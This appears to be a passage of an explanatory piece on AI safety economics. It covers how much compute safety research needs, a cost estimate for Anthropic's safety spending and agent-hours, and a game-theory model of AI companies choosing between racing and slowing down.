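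Bengio and colleagues also warn that training larger models with more compute improves many capabilities but won't by itself solve the main safety problems, some of which may need breakthroughs. A minimum share of compute would give researchers more chances to test ideas, but they would still have to come up with those ideas.

Under Gan's formula, if 90 percent of safety learning needs no compute of its own, raising safety's share of compute from 5 to 14.8 percent speeds up that learning by only about 7 percent. Taking compute from capability research is then the better choice whether or not customers can use the freed chips, mainly because slower development gives safety staff more time.

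A 25 percent share would also raise Anthropic's safety compute from roughly $720 million a year to $4.5 billion, at the company's early 2026 rate of spending. If the number of safety researchers stayed the same, each would have about six times as much compute. They could use much of it to run AI agents. At the $22 an hour that Anthropic reported for its small-model experiment, $4.5 billion a year would pay for about 23,000 agents running around the clock. But the company would probably have to hire more researchers to check the results.

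Extra compute for safety makes no difference in the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), because safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate that neither of the model's two companies can change. The companies race to improve their AI, and a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible when the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge. They can reduce the danger only by slowing down.

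Fudenberg and Koh find that two rival companies that care only about profit will sometimes slow down without a regulator. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high enough, each slows down near the limit of what is safe, because racing ahead would put its future profits at risk. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible. Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain. Secrecy makes it harder, because a company that can hide how capable its internal models are until it releases them can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.
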